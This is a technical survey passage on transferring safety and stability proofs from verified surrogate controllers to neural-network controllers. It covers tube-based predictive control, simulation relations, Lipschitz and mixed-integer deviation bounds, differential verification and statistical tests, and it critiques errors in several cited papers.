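| Plant and controller bounded separately | 1.9 | 6.8 | about 4,180 |

With L = 1.2, the tightened safe set is empty from step 17 onwards. This constant would be right for a controller that computes its actions in advance and applies them without observing the state, because nothing would then correct errors. The last row comes from adding the plant's constant, 1.2, to the controller's, 0.7. The sum is a valid bound, but using it amounts to assuming that the controller increases errors, because a Lipschitz constant describes the size of the controller's response but not its sign.

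When the surrogate is discontinuous, the comparison must be made at the surrogate's state. Suppose the network computes u = −0.7x, and the surrogate is a decision tree that divides the interval from −1 to 1 into ten equal pieces and applies to each piece the network's action at its midpoint. The tree's action is −0.07 between 0 and 0.2, and −0.21 between 0.2 and 0.4, so two states on either side of 0.2, however close together, move to states about 0.14 apart. The tree's closed loop therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and a comparison at the network's state gives no bound.

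The network's loop, however, has the constant 0.5, and the deviation is at most 0.07, so comparing the two loops at the tree's state limits their separation to 0.14 for all time. From any start in the safe set, the tree brings the state to within 0.57 of the origin in one step and keeps it there. The network's state therefore stays within 0.71 of the origin after the first step, so the tree's proof also covers the network.

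With several state variables, L also depends on the norm used to measure distance. Suppose the closed loop turns a separation (a, b) into (0.5a + b, 0.5b). Every separation eventually shrinks toward zero, but (1, 1) first becomes (1.5, 0.5), so L is 1.5 in the infinity norm. After 20 steps the recursion therefore allows a separation about 6,650 times as large as the one-step error L_u·ε, although the true separation never exceeds six times that error. If the engineer measures distance as the larger of |a| and 4|b|, L falls to 0.75 and the bound is 16 times the one-step error, however many steps are taken. This bound is still loose because the new norm multiplies an error in b by four.

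### Tubes in predictive control

Predictive control has the same difficulty when its plans ignore feedback. A controller that plans 20 steps ahead for the scalar plant and allows for an action error of 0.01 at each step would have to reserve a margin of 1.87 at the end of its plan, which is more than the safe set has room for.

Tube-based predictive control is the standard remedy. For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, the controller plans a nominal trajectory z with actions v, as if there were no disturbances. The action it sends to the plant is

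u = v + K(x − z),

where the second term pushes the real state back towards the plan. The error e = x − z then follows e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w, whatever the plan happens to be. The engineer computes a robust invariant set E for this error once, in advance. A real state that starts within E of the plan stays within E of it for good. The planner only has to keep z in X ⊖ E and v in U ⊖ KE, where KE is the set of all corrections the feedback may need.

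In the scalar example with K = −0.7, E is the interval from −0.02 to 0.02. A plan of any length must stay between −0.98 and 0.98 and leave 0.014 of the actuator's range for corrections.

When a proof about a surrogate is extended to a network, the surrogate's run serves as the nominal trajectory. The engineer cannot add a correcting term without changing the network that will run on the plant, so the correction must already be present in either the surrogate's or the network's response to errors, depending on where one compares the two controllers. Perhaps nobody designed that response for this purpose.

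Hertneck and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear plants in 2018. They assume that some feedback κ can steer the plant from a state x towards a planned trajectory z, and that a function V measures the progress. V lies between c_l·‖x − z‖² and c_u·‖x − z‖², and each step under κ reduces it to at most ρV, with ρ below 1. These conditions need to hold only when x and z are close. Since V behaves like a squared distance, the bound on the distance shrinks by a factor of √ρ per step, and converting between V and ordinary distance loosens that bound by a factor of √(c_u/c_l).

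Their controller keeps the predicted state at step k inside a safe set whose limits are smaller by the fraction

ε_k = ε_H·(1 − (√ρ)ᵏ)/(1 − √ρ).

This solves the recursion above with L = √ρ. The constant ε_H is the effect of one action error as a fraction of the limits.

Because the margins grow along each plan, the controller can always find a new one. Suppose it has a plan that satisfies all the tightened limits, and it applies the first action with an error. One step later, the state predicted for step k+1 becomes the prediction for step k, where the margin is smaller by ε_{k+1} − ε_k = ε_H·(√ρ)ᵏ. The error shifts the start of the new plan, but κ shrinks its effect on the prediction for step k by the same factor, (√ρ)ᵏ, so the smaller margin leaves room for it. The old plan, corrected by κ and extended by one step, therefore satisfies the new limits. The optimisation has a solution at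 every step, so the guarantee holds indefinitely, although each plan covers a finite time. The proof uses κ only to show that a solution exists, and the plant never runs under it.

The paper's example is a chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, each of which may deviate from its target by up to 0.2. The problem comes from a 2011 paper on tube-based control by Mayne, Kerrigan and colleagues. With ε_H = 0.0022, ρ = 0.9913 and plans of 180 steps, the limits shrink by 0.2% at the first step, 16% halfway and 27% at the end, from 0.2 to 0.145. Without contraction they would shrink by 40%. The feedback helps less than in the scalar example because ρ is so close to 1 that errors take a long time to die out.

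Most of the 27% reduction is due to the actuator. A single ε_H has to cover both the state limits and the additional coolant flow that κ might add, so Hertneck and colleagues use the larger of the two requirements. Their constants imply that the state limits alone would need to shrink by only about 7%. Their general formula would have given a reduction of more than 80%, and they reached 27% by estimating κ's control effort more tightly.

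This kind of tightening made realistic deviations tolerable. Earlier designs used plain Lipschitz constants, and Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) remark in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* that the deviation those designs permit is typically too small to achieve in practice. They add that even with the better tightening, keeping the deviation below a small bound everywhere in the state space can be hard for large systems.

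Their own method needs no such bound. The network outputs a whole plan, which the controller simulates on the model at every step. The controller uses the plan if it respects the constraints and its objective value is no higher than that of the previous plan, shifted by one step and completed by a simple backup controller. Otherwise it falls back on the previous plan. This gives safety for any network, as long as the model is exact and the first plan is safe. In their examples, the method took one to four orders of magnitude less computing time than solving the optimisation, while the same networks without the check violated constraints. But the guarantee applies only to the network combined with the fallback. The method also needs a network that outputs plans, whereas most networks trained by reinforcement learning output one action at a time.

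### Approximate simulation relations

The tube argument is a special case of a relation between two systems that Girard and Pappas introduced in 2007, according to *Towards Scalable Synthesis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2016). Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, state it for a source system and a target system whose outputs one can compare, such as the positions of two vehicles. A set of pairs of states, one from each system, is an approximate simulation relation with precision δ if:

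1. every initial state of the source forms a pair with some initial state of the target;
2. the outputs of the two states in any pair are at most δ apart;
3. for every pair and every input to the source, some input to the target leads to another pair.

By induction, every run of the source has a run of the target that stays within δ of it.

To transfer a safety proof, we treat the network's closed loop as the source and the surrogate's as the target, with disturbances as inputs and states as outputs. If L is below 1, the pairs of states at most r = L_u·ε/(1 − L) apart form such a relation. Both loops start from the same state, so their initial states form one of these pairs. The third condition holds because, if the surrogate receives the same disturbance as the network, the next states are at most L·r + L_u·ε apart, which equals r.

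Safety requires a surrogate run near every network run. Having a network run near every surrogate run is not enough, because the network could also do something the surrogate never does.

The general form is useful when the two systems differ in more than the controller. They may have different numbers of state variables, so a surrogate verified on a simplified model can still be related to a network on a detailed one. Relations can also be chained, and *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) uses this fact. A relation from one system to a second and another from the second to a third give a relation from the first to the third, and their precisions add by the triangle inequality. An engineer could relate the network on the detailed model to the network on the simple model, then relate that to a tree on the simple model, and shrink the safe set by the sum of the two precisions.

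Finding a relation for nonlinear systems is hard, and Nadali and colleagues train neural networks to do it. One network, V, gives each pair of states a score between 0 and 1, and the relation consists of pairs that score at least 0.5 and have close outputs. Another network, the interface function, computes the target's action from both states and the source's action. Training checks the conditions with some margin at grid points, and Lipschitz constants extend them to the points in between. The researchers report a precision of 0.02 for car models with three and five state variables, after 20 minutes of training on 50 million grid points, and 0.05 for a double pendulum after 12 hours. They say the method's main limit is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

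The car result does not hold as printed. One condition requires that whenever a pair scores at least 0.5 + η, the next pair scores higher by at least η. With the paper's η of 0.3, a pair that scores 0.8 would have to lead to one that scores 1.1, but no score can exceed 1. The proof would still work with the car's constants under a weaker condition, that the next pair also scores at least 0.5 + η, but the paper does not report a check of that condition. The reported Lipschitz constant of the interface function, about 0.00008, is also suspiciously small. Inputs ten units apart would receive actions that differ by less than 0.001, so the larger car model would steer almost identically in every situation.

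Even a sound relation of this type would not certify an existing network, because the interface function is a new controller, trained to follow the source, and it needs a simulation of the source running alongside. To certify an existing network, the engineer would have to keep that network unchanged as the controller and search only for the relation.

### Distance from a reference model

Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, do start from a finished network. They compare its closed loop with a trusted reference model, a linear plant under a classical controller, and bound the distance between the two outputs. The reference model corresponds to the surrogate. They split the difference between the two actions in the same way as the comparison at the surrogate's state:

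π_N(x) − π_S(s) = [π_N(s) − π_S(s)] + [π_N(x) − π_N(s)].

The first bracket is the training error in the reference state. The second is the network's matrix of derivatives, evaluated somewhere between s and x, times the separation x − s. This form keeps the signs of the network's response, which a Lipschitz constant for the controller alone would lose.

The analysis replaces the parts of the loop that are hard to model, such as friction, delays and the remaining training error, with integral quadratic constraints. These inequalities limit a component's output signal in terms of its input signal, added up over time. A solver then looks for a function, similar to a Lyapunov function, that proves a bound on the distance between the outputs. The analysis works in continuous time and requires a known starting state and a differentiable network, which rules out rectified linear units.

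Zenati and Aouf prove bounds on both the square root of the integrated squared error and the largest error at any moment. Safety depends on the largest error, but for both examples they report the integral bound and draw it as a band around the reference trajectory. The integral bound does not justify this band in general. An error of size 1 that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second contributes only 0.01 to the integral measure, yet it may take the output far outside the band.

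Their first example is a single-joint robot arm controlled by a network with 13 hidden neurons. The integral error is at most 4% of the combined size of the reference input and state. However, the printed figures are inconsistent. They imply that near the arm's resting position, the network pushes it away from that position with a gain of 11.21, while gravity pulls it back with a gain of only 10. Such a loop is unstable and has no finite error bound. Since the simulated arm follows the reference closely, at least one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

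The second example is a Mars lander controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons. The bounds are 10 to 20% for its position and 1 to 2.5% for its velocity. In 100 simulated descents that began several kilometres away, the lander came down within 170 metres of the target in one horizontal direction and within 460 metres in the other. A reference trajectory would have to stay roughly that far from every hazard for its safety to carry over to the network. Zenati and Aouf plot two descents, both inside the band, and label one a failed landing.

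## Bounding the deviation with certainty

The theorems on invariant sets and tubes assume a known deviation bound ε. To apply them, an engineer has to find a number that the deviation does not exceed at any of the infinitely many states in a set. Running both controllers at sampled states is not enough by itself, because the deviation may be larger at states that were not sampled.

### Samples and Lipschitz constants

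If neither controller can change much over a short distance, a small deviation at one state implies a small deviation nearby. Let ℓ_N and ℓ_S be the Lipschitz constants of the network and the surrogate themselves, as opposed to their closed loops. For any state x and any sample p,

d(x) = d(p) + [π_N(x) − π_N(p)] − [π_S(x) − π_S(p)].

The two brackets have sizes of at most ℓ_N·‖x − p‖ and ℓ_S·‖x − p‖. Suppose that every state in the set lies within a distance δ, the covering radius, of some sample. Then the deviation is nowhere larger than

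ε = ε_D + (ℓ_N + ℓ_S)·δ,

where ε_D is the largest deviation at any sample.

In the earlier example, the network is u = −0.3x, the surrogate is u = −0.7x, and the tolerance is 0.5. The largest deviation at the samples is 0.4, and the two Lipschitz constants add up to 1. With 21 evenly spaced samples between −1 and 1, the covering radius is 0.05 and ε is 0.45, so the proof transfers. With five samples, the radius is 0.25 and ε is 0.65, which exceeds the tolerance even though the true maximum deviation is still 0.4.

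The deviation in this example is 0.4x, which changes at a rate of 0.4, but the formula uses a rate of 1. Adding the two constants allows for one controller rising while the other falls, but a good surrogate rises and falls with the network. This overestimate matters because the number of samples needed to cover a set with n state variables grows as (1/δ)ⁿ. With four state variables, doubling the sum of the constants halves the allowed radius δ and requires sixteen times as many samples.

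### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

A feedforward network repeatedly multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to each neuron. Multiplying by the matrix magnifies distances by at most the matrix's norm. Adding the constant vector leaves distances unchanged. The activation function magnifies distances by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying these factors across all layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

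This product is easy to compute but can be far too large. For example, a network with one input x can have two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and output the first minus the second. The output always equals x, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each of the two weight matrices has norm √2, so the product is 2. Chaining copies of this network doubles the product with each added hidden layer, so with ten hidden layers the product is 1,024, although the true constant is still 1.

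A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices, can give a tighter bound than the product of the norms by considering all the layers at once. It uses the fact that a ReLU neuron's output never changes by more than its input, or in the opposite direction. If the input changes by a and the output by b, then b(a − b) ≥ 0. The program finds the smallest Lipschitz constant that follows from a weighted sum of these inequalities. Suppose a network's first matrix doubles only the first of two inputs, and its last matrix doubles only the second. The product of the norms is 4, but neither input is doubled twice, and the semidefinite program finds the correct constant of 2. For the chain of ten layers, it still gives 1,024, because the inequalities allow both neurons in a pair to respond fully at the same time, when in fact one of them is always off.

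Ruling this out requires a local bound, which applies to only part of the state space. For positive x, the neuron ReLU(−x) is off and the constant is exactly 1. In general, the engineer cuts the set into pieces and works out which neurons are always on or always off in each piece. If every neuron is one or the other, the network is linear on that piece and its constant there is the norm of a single matrix. The samples can also be further apart where the constant is small. However, the number of pieces can become enormous.

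There is therefore no fixed ratio between these bounds. Training can also make the crude one tight. After each training step, Alsmeier and colleagues compute the product for their network and, if it exceeds a chosen limit (3.5 in their reactor example), shrink all the weight matrices by a common factor to bring it back within the limit. The predictive controller that their network imitates has a slope of about 3.15 in places, so the network's true constant is probably not much lower, and no other bound could be much tighter than the product. In distillation, the engineer can train the surrogate this way but has to accept the network it imitates as it is. If that network came from ordinary reinforcement learning, its weights have had no such limit.

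### The reactor certificate

Alsmeier and colleagues use the covering formula in reverse to decide how much training data they need. They want ε = 0.05 and plan for an error of at most 0.01 at the samples. With 3.5 for the network and an estimated 3.1531 for the predictive controller, the covering radius may be at most

δ = (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.5 + 3.1531) = 0.0060.

In four dimensions, the centre of a cube is one edge length from its corners, so a grid with a spacing of 0.0060 has the required covering radius of 0.0060. The estimated invariant set contains 6,417,883 grid points, and the predictive controller must solve an optimisation problem at each one. At the reported average of 20.73 milliseconds per problem, this would take about 37 hours on a single processor thread. The same grid would take much less computing time with a distilled surrogate, because neither the surrogate nor the network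 has to solve an optimisation problem.

After training, the largest error at any sample was 0.0014. The covering formula then gives a deviation bound of 0.0414, of which 0.0400 allows for the gaps between samples. In 100 simulated runs with 16,000 control steps in total, the largest deviation was 8.62 × 10⁻⁴, about 48 times smaller than the bound. A finer grid or smaller Lipschitz constants would tighten the bound, but more training would hardly improve it.

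The certificate also depends on quantities that Alsmeier and colleagues estimated rather than proved. They took the predictive controller's constant to be the largest slope they measured by finite differences at 10,000 points. The controller may be steeper between those points, so this estimate is only a lower bound on the constant, and the proof requires an upper bound. But the training error was small enough that the bound of 0.05 would still hold if the true constant were as high as 4.59, 45% above the estimate.

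The invariant set is also an estimate. In addition, the samples all lie inside the estimated set, so a state just inside its edge may be missing its nearest grid points and lie more than 0.0060 from any sample. Keeping an extra layer of grid points outside the set would solve this, as long as the predictive controller has a solution at those points.

A nonlinear predictive controller may also jump from one action to another at certain states, and it has no Lipschitz constant across such a jump. The theorem by Alsmeier and colleagues therefore requires each state to have a sample that is close enough and in the same smooth region of the controller. The regions can have any shape, so no grid spacing guarantees such a sample, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on this condition. The condition is stricter than necessary where the controller is continuous across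 the border between two regions, since the largest slope on either side still limits how much the action can change along a straight line to the sample.

Most of these problems disappear when both controllers are networks, because the engineer can then bound both constants from the weights. A decision tree reintroduces the jumps and needs a separate bound for each leaf.

### Exact optimisation

For linear plants, Fabiani and Goulart use a solver instead of sampling to find the state in the safe set where the deviation is largest. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

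Each ReLU neuron needs one such binary variable, b, which is 1 when the neuron is on. Let z be the neuron's input, y its output, and l < 0 < u known limits on z. The constraints

0 ≤ y ≤ u·b and z ≤ y ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

force y = z when b is 1 and y = 0 when b is 0. Together, the constraints for all neurons describe the network exactly.

The predictive controller is harder to describe because its action is the solution of an optimisation problem. For a linear plant with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the action is a piecewise linear function of the state, but listing the pieces is often impractical. In the oscillator examples described earlier, the explicit controller has 2,235 pieces for one arrangement of masses and 9,161 for another, and Fabiani and Goulart stopped the calculation after an hour for the other four. Instead, they write down the conditions that an optimal solution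 must satisfy. One condition is that each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero, and a binary variable can represent which of the two applies. The solver can then search over states, neurons and constraints together without listing the pieces.

Apart from the solver's rounding errors, the result is exact for the infinity norm and the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute values of the components. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives a valid upper bound on the deviation, though the bound may be loose. The solver also identifies the state with the largest deviation. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data, and someone distilling a surrogate could do the same.

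The surrogate need not be a predictive controller. A small ReLU network can be encoded in the same program with one binary variable per neuron. In *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, Fabiani and Goulart (2022) extend the method to linear plants whose matrices vary unpredictably within known limits. One of the controllers they consider divides the invariant set into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and applies a different linear law in each. They prove that another, which solves a small optimisation problem at every step, is also continuous and piecewise linear, so the same kind of program can find its largest deviation from a network.

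### Why stability needs a second number

Knowing the largest deviation is enough to prove safety, but not to prove that the system comes to rest at the origin. Consider the surrogate u = −0.7x again and a network that computes u = −0.7x + 0.01·sin(100x). The deviation never exceeds 0.01, which guarantees that the state converges to the interval [−0.02, 0.02]. But the deviation has a slope of 1 at the origin. Adding this to the surrogate's closed-loop slope of 0.5 gives 1.5, so small displacements grow. A state that starts slightly to the right of the origin moves away and settles at about 0.019.

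To rule this out, the deviation must shrink as the state approaches the resting point. If it is zero at the origin and has Lipschitz constant λ, its size at x is at most λ|x|. In this example, the size of the next state is then at most (0.5 + λ)|x|, so the system converges to the origin if λ is below 0.5. Fabiani and Goulart compute λ exactly with another mixed-integer program. On each linear piece, the network and the predictive controller each have a gain matrix, which describes how the action responds to the state, and λ is the largest norm of the difference between the two matrices over all pieces. This gives a tighter bound than the covering formula, which adds the two constants even if the controllers respond almost identically.

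The program finds the predictive controller's gain without listing the controller's pieces. It shifts the state by one unit along each axis in turn, holds fixed the set of constraints satisfied with equality, and computes the change in the action. The same technique gives the controller's Lipschitz constant, which Alsmeier and colleagues had to estimate for their nonlinear plant. Fabiani and Goulart tested the technique on seven problems from the literature and compared it with a standard toolbox that lists all the pieces. On one problem, the toolbox gave 16.6, while the exact value is 16.1.

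For the oscillators they computed λ only on the small region around the resting point where the largest deviation allows the system to settle. They used a laptop, and these are the results:

| Arrangement | Neurons | Largest deviation | Time (s) | λ | Limit on λ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 | 13 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 8 |
| b | 42 | 0.007 | 225 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1 |
| c | 73 | 0.283 | 1,179 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 278 |
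| d | 62 | 0.009 | 825 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 43 |
| e | 62 | 0.007 | 1,083 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 36 |
| f | 63 | 0.031 | 2,126 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1,371 |

Arrangements c and f are the two failures mentioned earlier. The network in arrangement f is accurate, with a largest deviation of only 0.031, but its response near the resting point may still be wrong.

The proof also requires the deviation to be exactly zero at the resting point. Training alone rarely achieves this, but subtracting the network's output at that point from all its outputs does. In distillation, the engineer can shift the surrogate instead, so that both controllers have the same resting point.

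The running times are long for such small networks. Fabiani and Goulart observe that the running time depends only weakly on the number of state variables but strongly on the number of actions. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, and a network with thousands of neurons needs thousands of them. Dividing the set into smaller regions helps, because many neurons are always on or always off throughout a small region and no longer need a binary variable.

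### Subtracting one network from the other

If the surrogate is also a network, the engineer can turn the deviation into the output of a single larger network. Xiang and Shao feed the same input to both networks and combine their weight matrices as blocks of a larger matrix, with zeros elsewhere so that neither network affects the other. If the surrogate has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its values along unchanged until the depths match. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. Any tool that can bound the output of a network can then bound the deviation over a set of inputs, and Xiang and Shao call this bound ρ. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) applies the same construction to a network and a copy whose weights have fewer bits, which is useful when the hardware runs a rounded version.

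Xiang and Shao test the method on a car with adaptive cruise control, travelling at about 30 metres per second and 83 to 86 metres behind another car when that car starts to brake. The network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the surrogate has two layers of five, and ρ is 1.0234. Since the output is an acceleration, this is a large deviation, about half the deceleration of the car in front. Computing the reachable tube for three seconds, or 300 control steps, took 12.355 seconds with the original network and 1.099 seconds with the surrogate. Xiang and Shao do not report how long it took to compute ρ. That calculation involves the large network but is done only once, whereas computing the tube requires a network analysis at every step.

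The paper's proposition and algorithm both mistakenly enlarge the surrogate's set of actions by a ball of radius ρ/2, when the radius has to be ρ. A smaller radius is possible only if the engineer also moves the centre. For example, when the difference is a single number between 0 and 1, adding 0.5 to the surrogate's output makes a radius of 0.5 sufficient.

If the computation followed the printed algorithm, the published tube allows for an error of 0.51 instead of 1.02. A constant additional error of 0.51 in the commanded acceleration, if uncorrected, would shift the car by about 1.7 metres in three seconds, so the tube may be too narrow by about that much. The safety result is probably still correct because the scenario is undemanding. The required distance at this speed is about 52 metres, and a car that did not react at all would still be about 76 metres behind after three seconds. It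 would have to accelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared throughout to get too close. The example is better evidence for the gain in speed than for the value of the safety check.

An earlier paper, *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022), uses the correct radius. It enlarges the set of unsafe outputs by the full deviation bound, rather than enlarging the surrogate's outputs. The paper tests this on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The surrogates have two layers of ten. For one safety property, checked without a closed loop, the surrogates were enough to prove 18 of 27 networks safe. Three of the other nine violate the property, and the remaining six are safe but had surrogates too inaccurate to prove it. Every safe network with a deviation bound of 0.0254 or less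 passed, and every one with a bound of 0.0369 or more failed.

The surrogates reduced total verification time by only about a fifth, not counting the time needed to compute the deviation bounds, though Xiang and Shao conclude that the reduction was significant. Checking all 27 original networks directly took about 2,240 seconds. Checking the surrogates took 13 seconds, but the nine unsettled cases then took another 1,790 seconds on the original networks. The slowest networks to verify were mostly the ones whose surrogates failed.

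In a closed loop, the deviation bound must also hold for every input the network receives along the tube. The printed algorithm for the cruise control does not check this. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) includes such a check. For a simulated quadrotor, the method takes the reachable set at one moment, enlarges it by a factor of 1.5 and builds a reduced network that is valid for that region. Whenever the tube leaves the region, the verifier goes back to the original network. The reduced network was valid for 60% of the remaining steps. In a separate open-loop example, a reduced network with 61% of the neurons shortened the verification time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time for the reduction.

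### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Placing two networks side by side can give loose bounds on their difference, because most fast verifiers approximate the possible values of each neuron without preserving the relationship between the networks. Suppose the networks are identical and interval arithmetic gives an output between 0 and 1 for each. The difference is always zero, but subtracting the intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. More sophisticated verifiers describe sets by zonotopes, in which several neurons can share the same source of uncertainty. These preserve more of the relationship, but each ReLU that could be either on or off adds a separate error term, and the terms from the two networks don't cancel.

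Differential verification solves this by bounding the difference itself at every layer. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, credit the approach to Paulsen and colleagues and combine it with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. The tool tracks three quantities for each neuron, namely its value in one network, its value in the other and the difference between them. At the input the difference is zero because both networks receive the same state. If the values in some layer are h and h′, and the weights and constants leading to the next layer are W, c and W′, c′, the difference in the next layer before the activation is

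(Wh + c) − (W′h′ + c′) = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′ + (c − c′).

The first term carries over the difference from the previous layer, and the other two are small if the networks have similar weights. After a ReLU, the difference lies between zero and its value before the ReLU. It is zero if both neurons are off and unchanged if both are on.

For example, suppose one network computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(0.9x), and x lies between −1 and 1. Bounding each output separately shows that their difference lies between −0.9 and 1. Tracking the difference gives 0.1x before the activation, which bounds the difference after it between −0.1 and 0.1. The true range is 0 to 0.1.

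This makes verification much faster in practice. Teuber and colleagues report that, in tests of whether two networks stay within ε of each other, VeryDiff's median speedup over its competitors was more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 times in the ninth. On networks for classifying particle collisions at CERN, the median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300 times. But deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

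The method also requires both networks to have the same number of layers and similar weights. VeryDiff can compensate for a narrower layer by adding rows of zeros. An engineer could pad a shallow surrogate with layers that change nothing, but its weights would then have little in common with the network's, and the term (W − W′)h′ would be large. Differential verification would therefore help little with the cruise control surrogate, which has two layers instead of five. It suits a surrogate made by pruning the network (removing connections or neurons) or by rounding its weights. That restricts how simple the surrogate can be, so the engineer has to choose between one that is easy to verify in closed loop and one that is easy to compare with the network. The gain also disappears when the outputs are discrete choices, since Teuber and colleagues find that tracking differences does not help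 to show that two networks always choose the same class.

Another possibility is to keep the weights and simplify the activation functions. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) replaces them with polynomials, because encrypted computation can only add and multiply, and extends VeryDiff to bound the resulting error. If σ is the original activation function and p the polynomial, then

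σ(x) − p(y) = [σ(x) − σ(y)] + [σ(y) − p(y)].

The first bracket is at most the old difference times the steepest slope of σ, and the second is at most the largest approximation error, so the new difference is at most the sum of these two bounds. The paper concerns encryption, but the same bound would apply to a polynomial surrogate for a controller.

Recent tools reduce the remaining looseness by dividing the problem into cases. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on the sign of the differences. Before a ReLU, a difference may be positive or negative, and the difference after it has the same sign or is zero. A single pair of linear bounds has to include impossible combinations, such as a positive difference that turns negative. Considering the two signs separately excludes them. On 817 problems, the paper's tool solved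 more and took less time than methods that split on whether each neuron is on or off. It can still fail to prove a true bound, because some approximation remains within each case.

Fukuda and colleagues compare two runs of a single network on slightly different inputs, not two different networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses the same problem with the zonotope method from VeryDiff. Neither bounds the deviation directly, but both can improve the covering argument. That argument uses ℓ_N·δ to limit how much the network's action can change between a state and the nearest sample. These tools can bound the same change directly, for all pairs of states within δ of each other. If the change is at most η_N for the network and η_S for the surrogate, the deviation bound becomes

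ε = ε_D + η_N + η_S,

and the engineer does not need a Lipschitz constant for either controller. This also works for networks with different numbers of layers and unrelated weights, since the verifier only ever compares a network with itself.

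## Statistical bounds on the deviation

The methods for bounding the deviation with certainty do not work for a controller that steers by camera images, because nobody has an exact formula for the image a camera produces in a given state. An engineer can still run the network from randomly chosen starting states and record how far its actions differ from the surrogate's. These records support a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than the guarantees from the theorems on invariant sets and tubes.

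Unlike a theorem that covers every starting state in a set, a statistical guarantee covers a start drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as the uniform distribution over that set. Let μ be the probability that the deviation stays within ε for the whole run from such a start. Sampling can only estimate μ, and a lucky sample can make a poor network look good, so the result takes the form "μ is at least 99%, with 99% confidence". The confidence is the chance that the sampling procedure produces a true statement.

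The safety proof still transfers to each run that stays within the surrogate's tolerance, whatever happens in other runs. If μ is at least 99%, the network is safe from at least 99% of random starts. The remaining starts may lie anywhere in the set, possibly all in one corner. A machine that starts 100 times a day could exceed the tolerance about once a day.

### Testing a fixed tolerance

Hertneck and colleagues developed such a test in 2018 for a chemical reactor. Their predictive controller tolerates action errors of up to 0.0051. They drew starting states uniformly from those where the controller has a solution, ran the network from each, and compared its action with the controller's at every step. A run counts as a success only if the difference stays within 0.0051 until the state reaches a small region around the target, where a simple controller with its own safety proof can take over.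 The finite runs don't test what the network would do afterwards, so the guarantee for unlimited time applies to the network together with that simple controller.

Scoring whole runs is essential because states along one run depend on each other, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence. Small error rates also add up over a run. If the bound fails at one state in a thousand, as many as one in ten 100-step runs may contain a failure.

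Suppose a share p of n independent runs succeeds. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its expected value. With confidence 1 − δ, it gives

μ ≥ p − √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Hertneck and colleagues used 34,980 runs and δ = 0.01, so the inequality subtracts 0.87 percentage points from their observed success rate of 99.87%. This guarantees a success rate of at least 99% with 99% confidence. The procedure, including training, took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer.

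A success rate of 99.87% means that about 45 of the sampled runs broke the bound, though those runs may still have been safe. Because the network's deviation exceeds 0.0051 at some states, further sampling cannot extend the guarantee to every starting state.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when nearly every run succeeds, because it allows for the largest variance that successes and failures could have. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, replace it with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance v observed in the sample. The amount to subtract becomes

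√(2v·ln(2/δ) / n) + 7·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

For the reactor, v is about 0.0013 and the formula subtracts only 0.10 percentage points, so the same runs would support a guarantee of 99.77%. A little over 2,000 runs with the same success rate would have been enough for a guarantee of 99%.

The reactor test also misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the network fails, the procedure enlarges the sample and tests again, which gives a poor network another chance to pass by luck. The published result passes by a very small margin, as one would expect from a procedure that stops at the first success. The effect is probably modest. Allowing for ten tests, each with a tenth of the permitted error, would raise the number of runs needed from about 35,000 to about 50,000.

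Yu and colleagues confirm a passing result on a fresh sample, so the stated confidence holds for a single attempt. But if the confirmation fails, they start again, retraining the network if necessary. Over ten confirmations, each at 99% confidence, there is up to a 10% chance that a network passes when it should not.

Passing the test is evidence of safety only if the imitated controller can tolerate the action error that the test allows. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) apply the same test to a power tool whose hammer strikes up to 40 times a second. Their network's output stayed within 2% of the output range from the predictive controller's throughout 97.99% of 35,000 simulated runs. This gives a lower bound of 97.12%, at 99% confidence, on the probability that a run stays within that limit. However,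 the predictive controller is only penalized for violating its state constraints, not prevented from doing so, and the paper describes no margin for a 2% action error, so the test certifies the imitation but not the safety of the tool.

The wrench runs also took place in a model partly learned from data, so the 97.12% applies only to that model. On the real tool, the angle between hammer and spindle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, which Benazet and colleagues say is probably because the model doesn't match the hardware.

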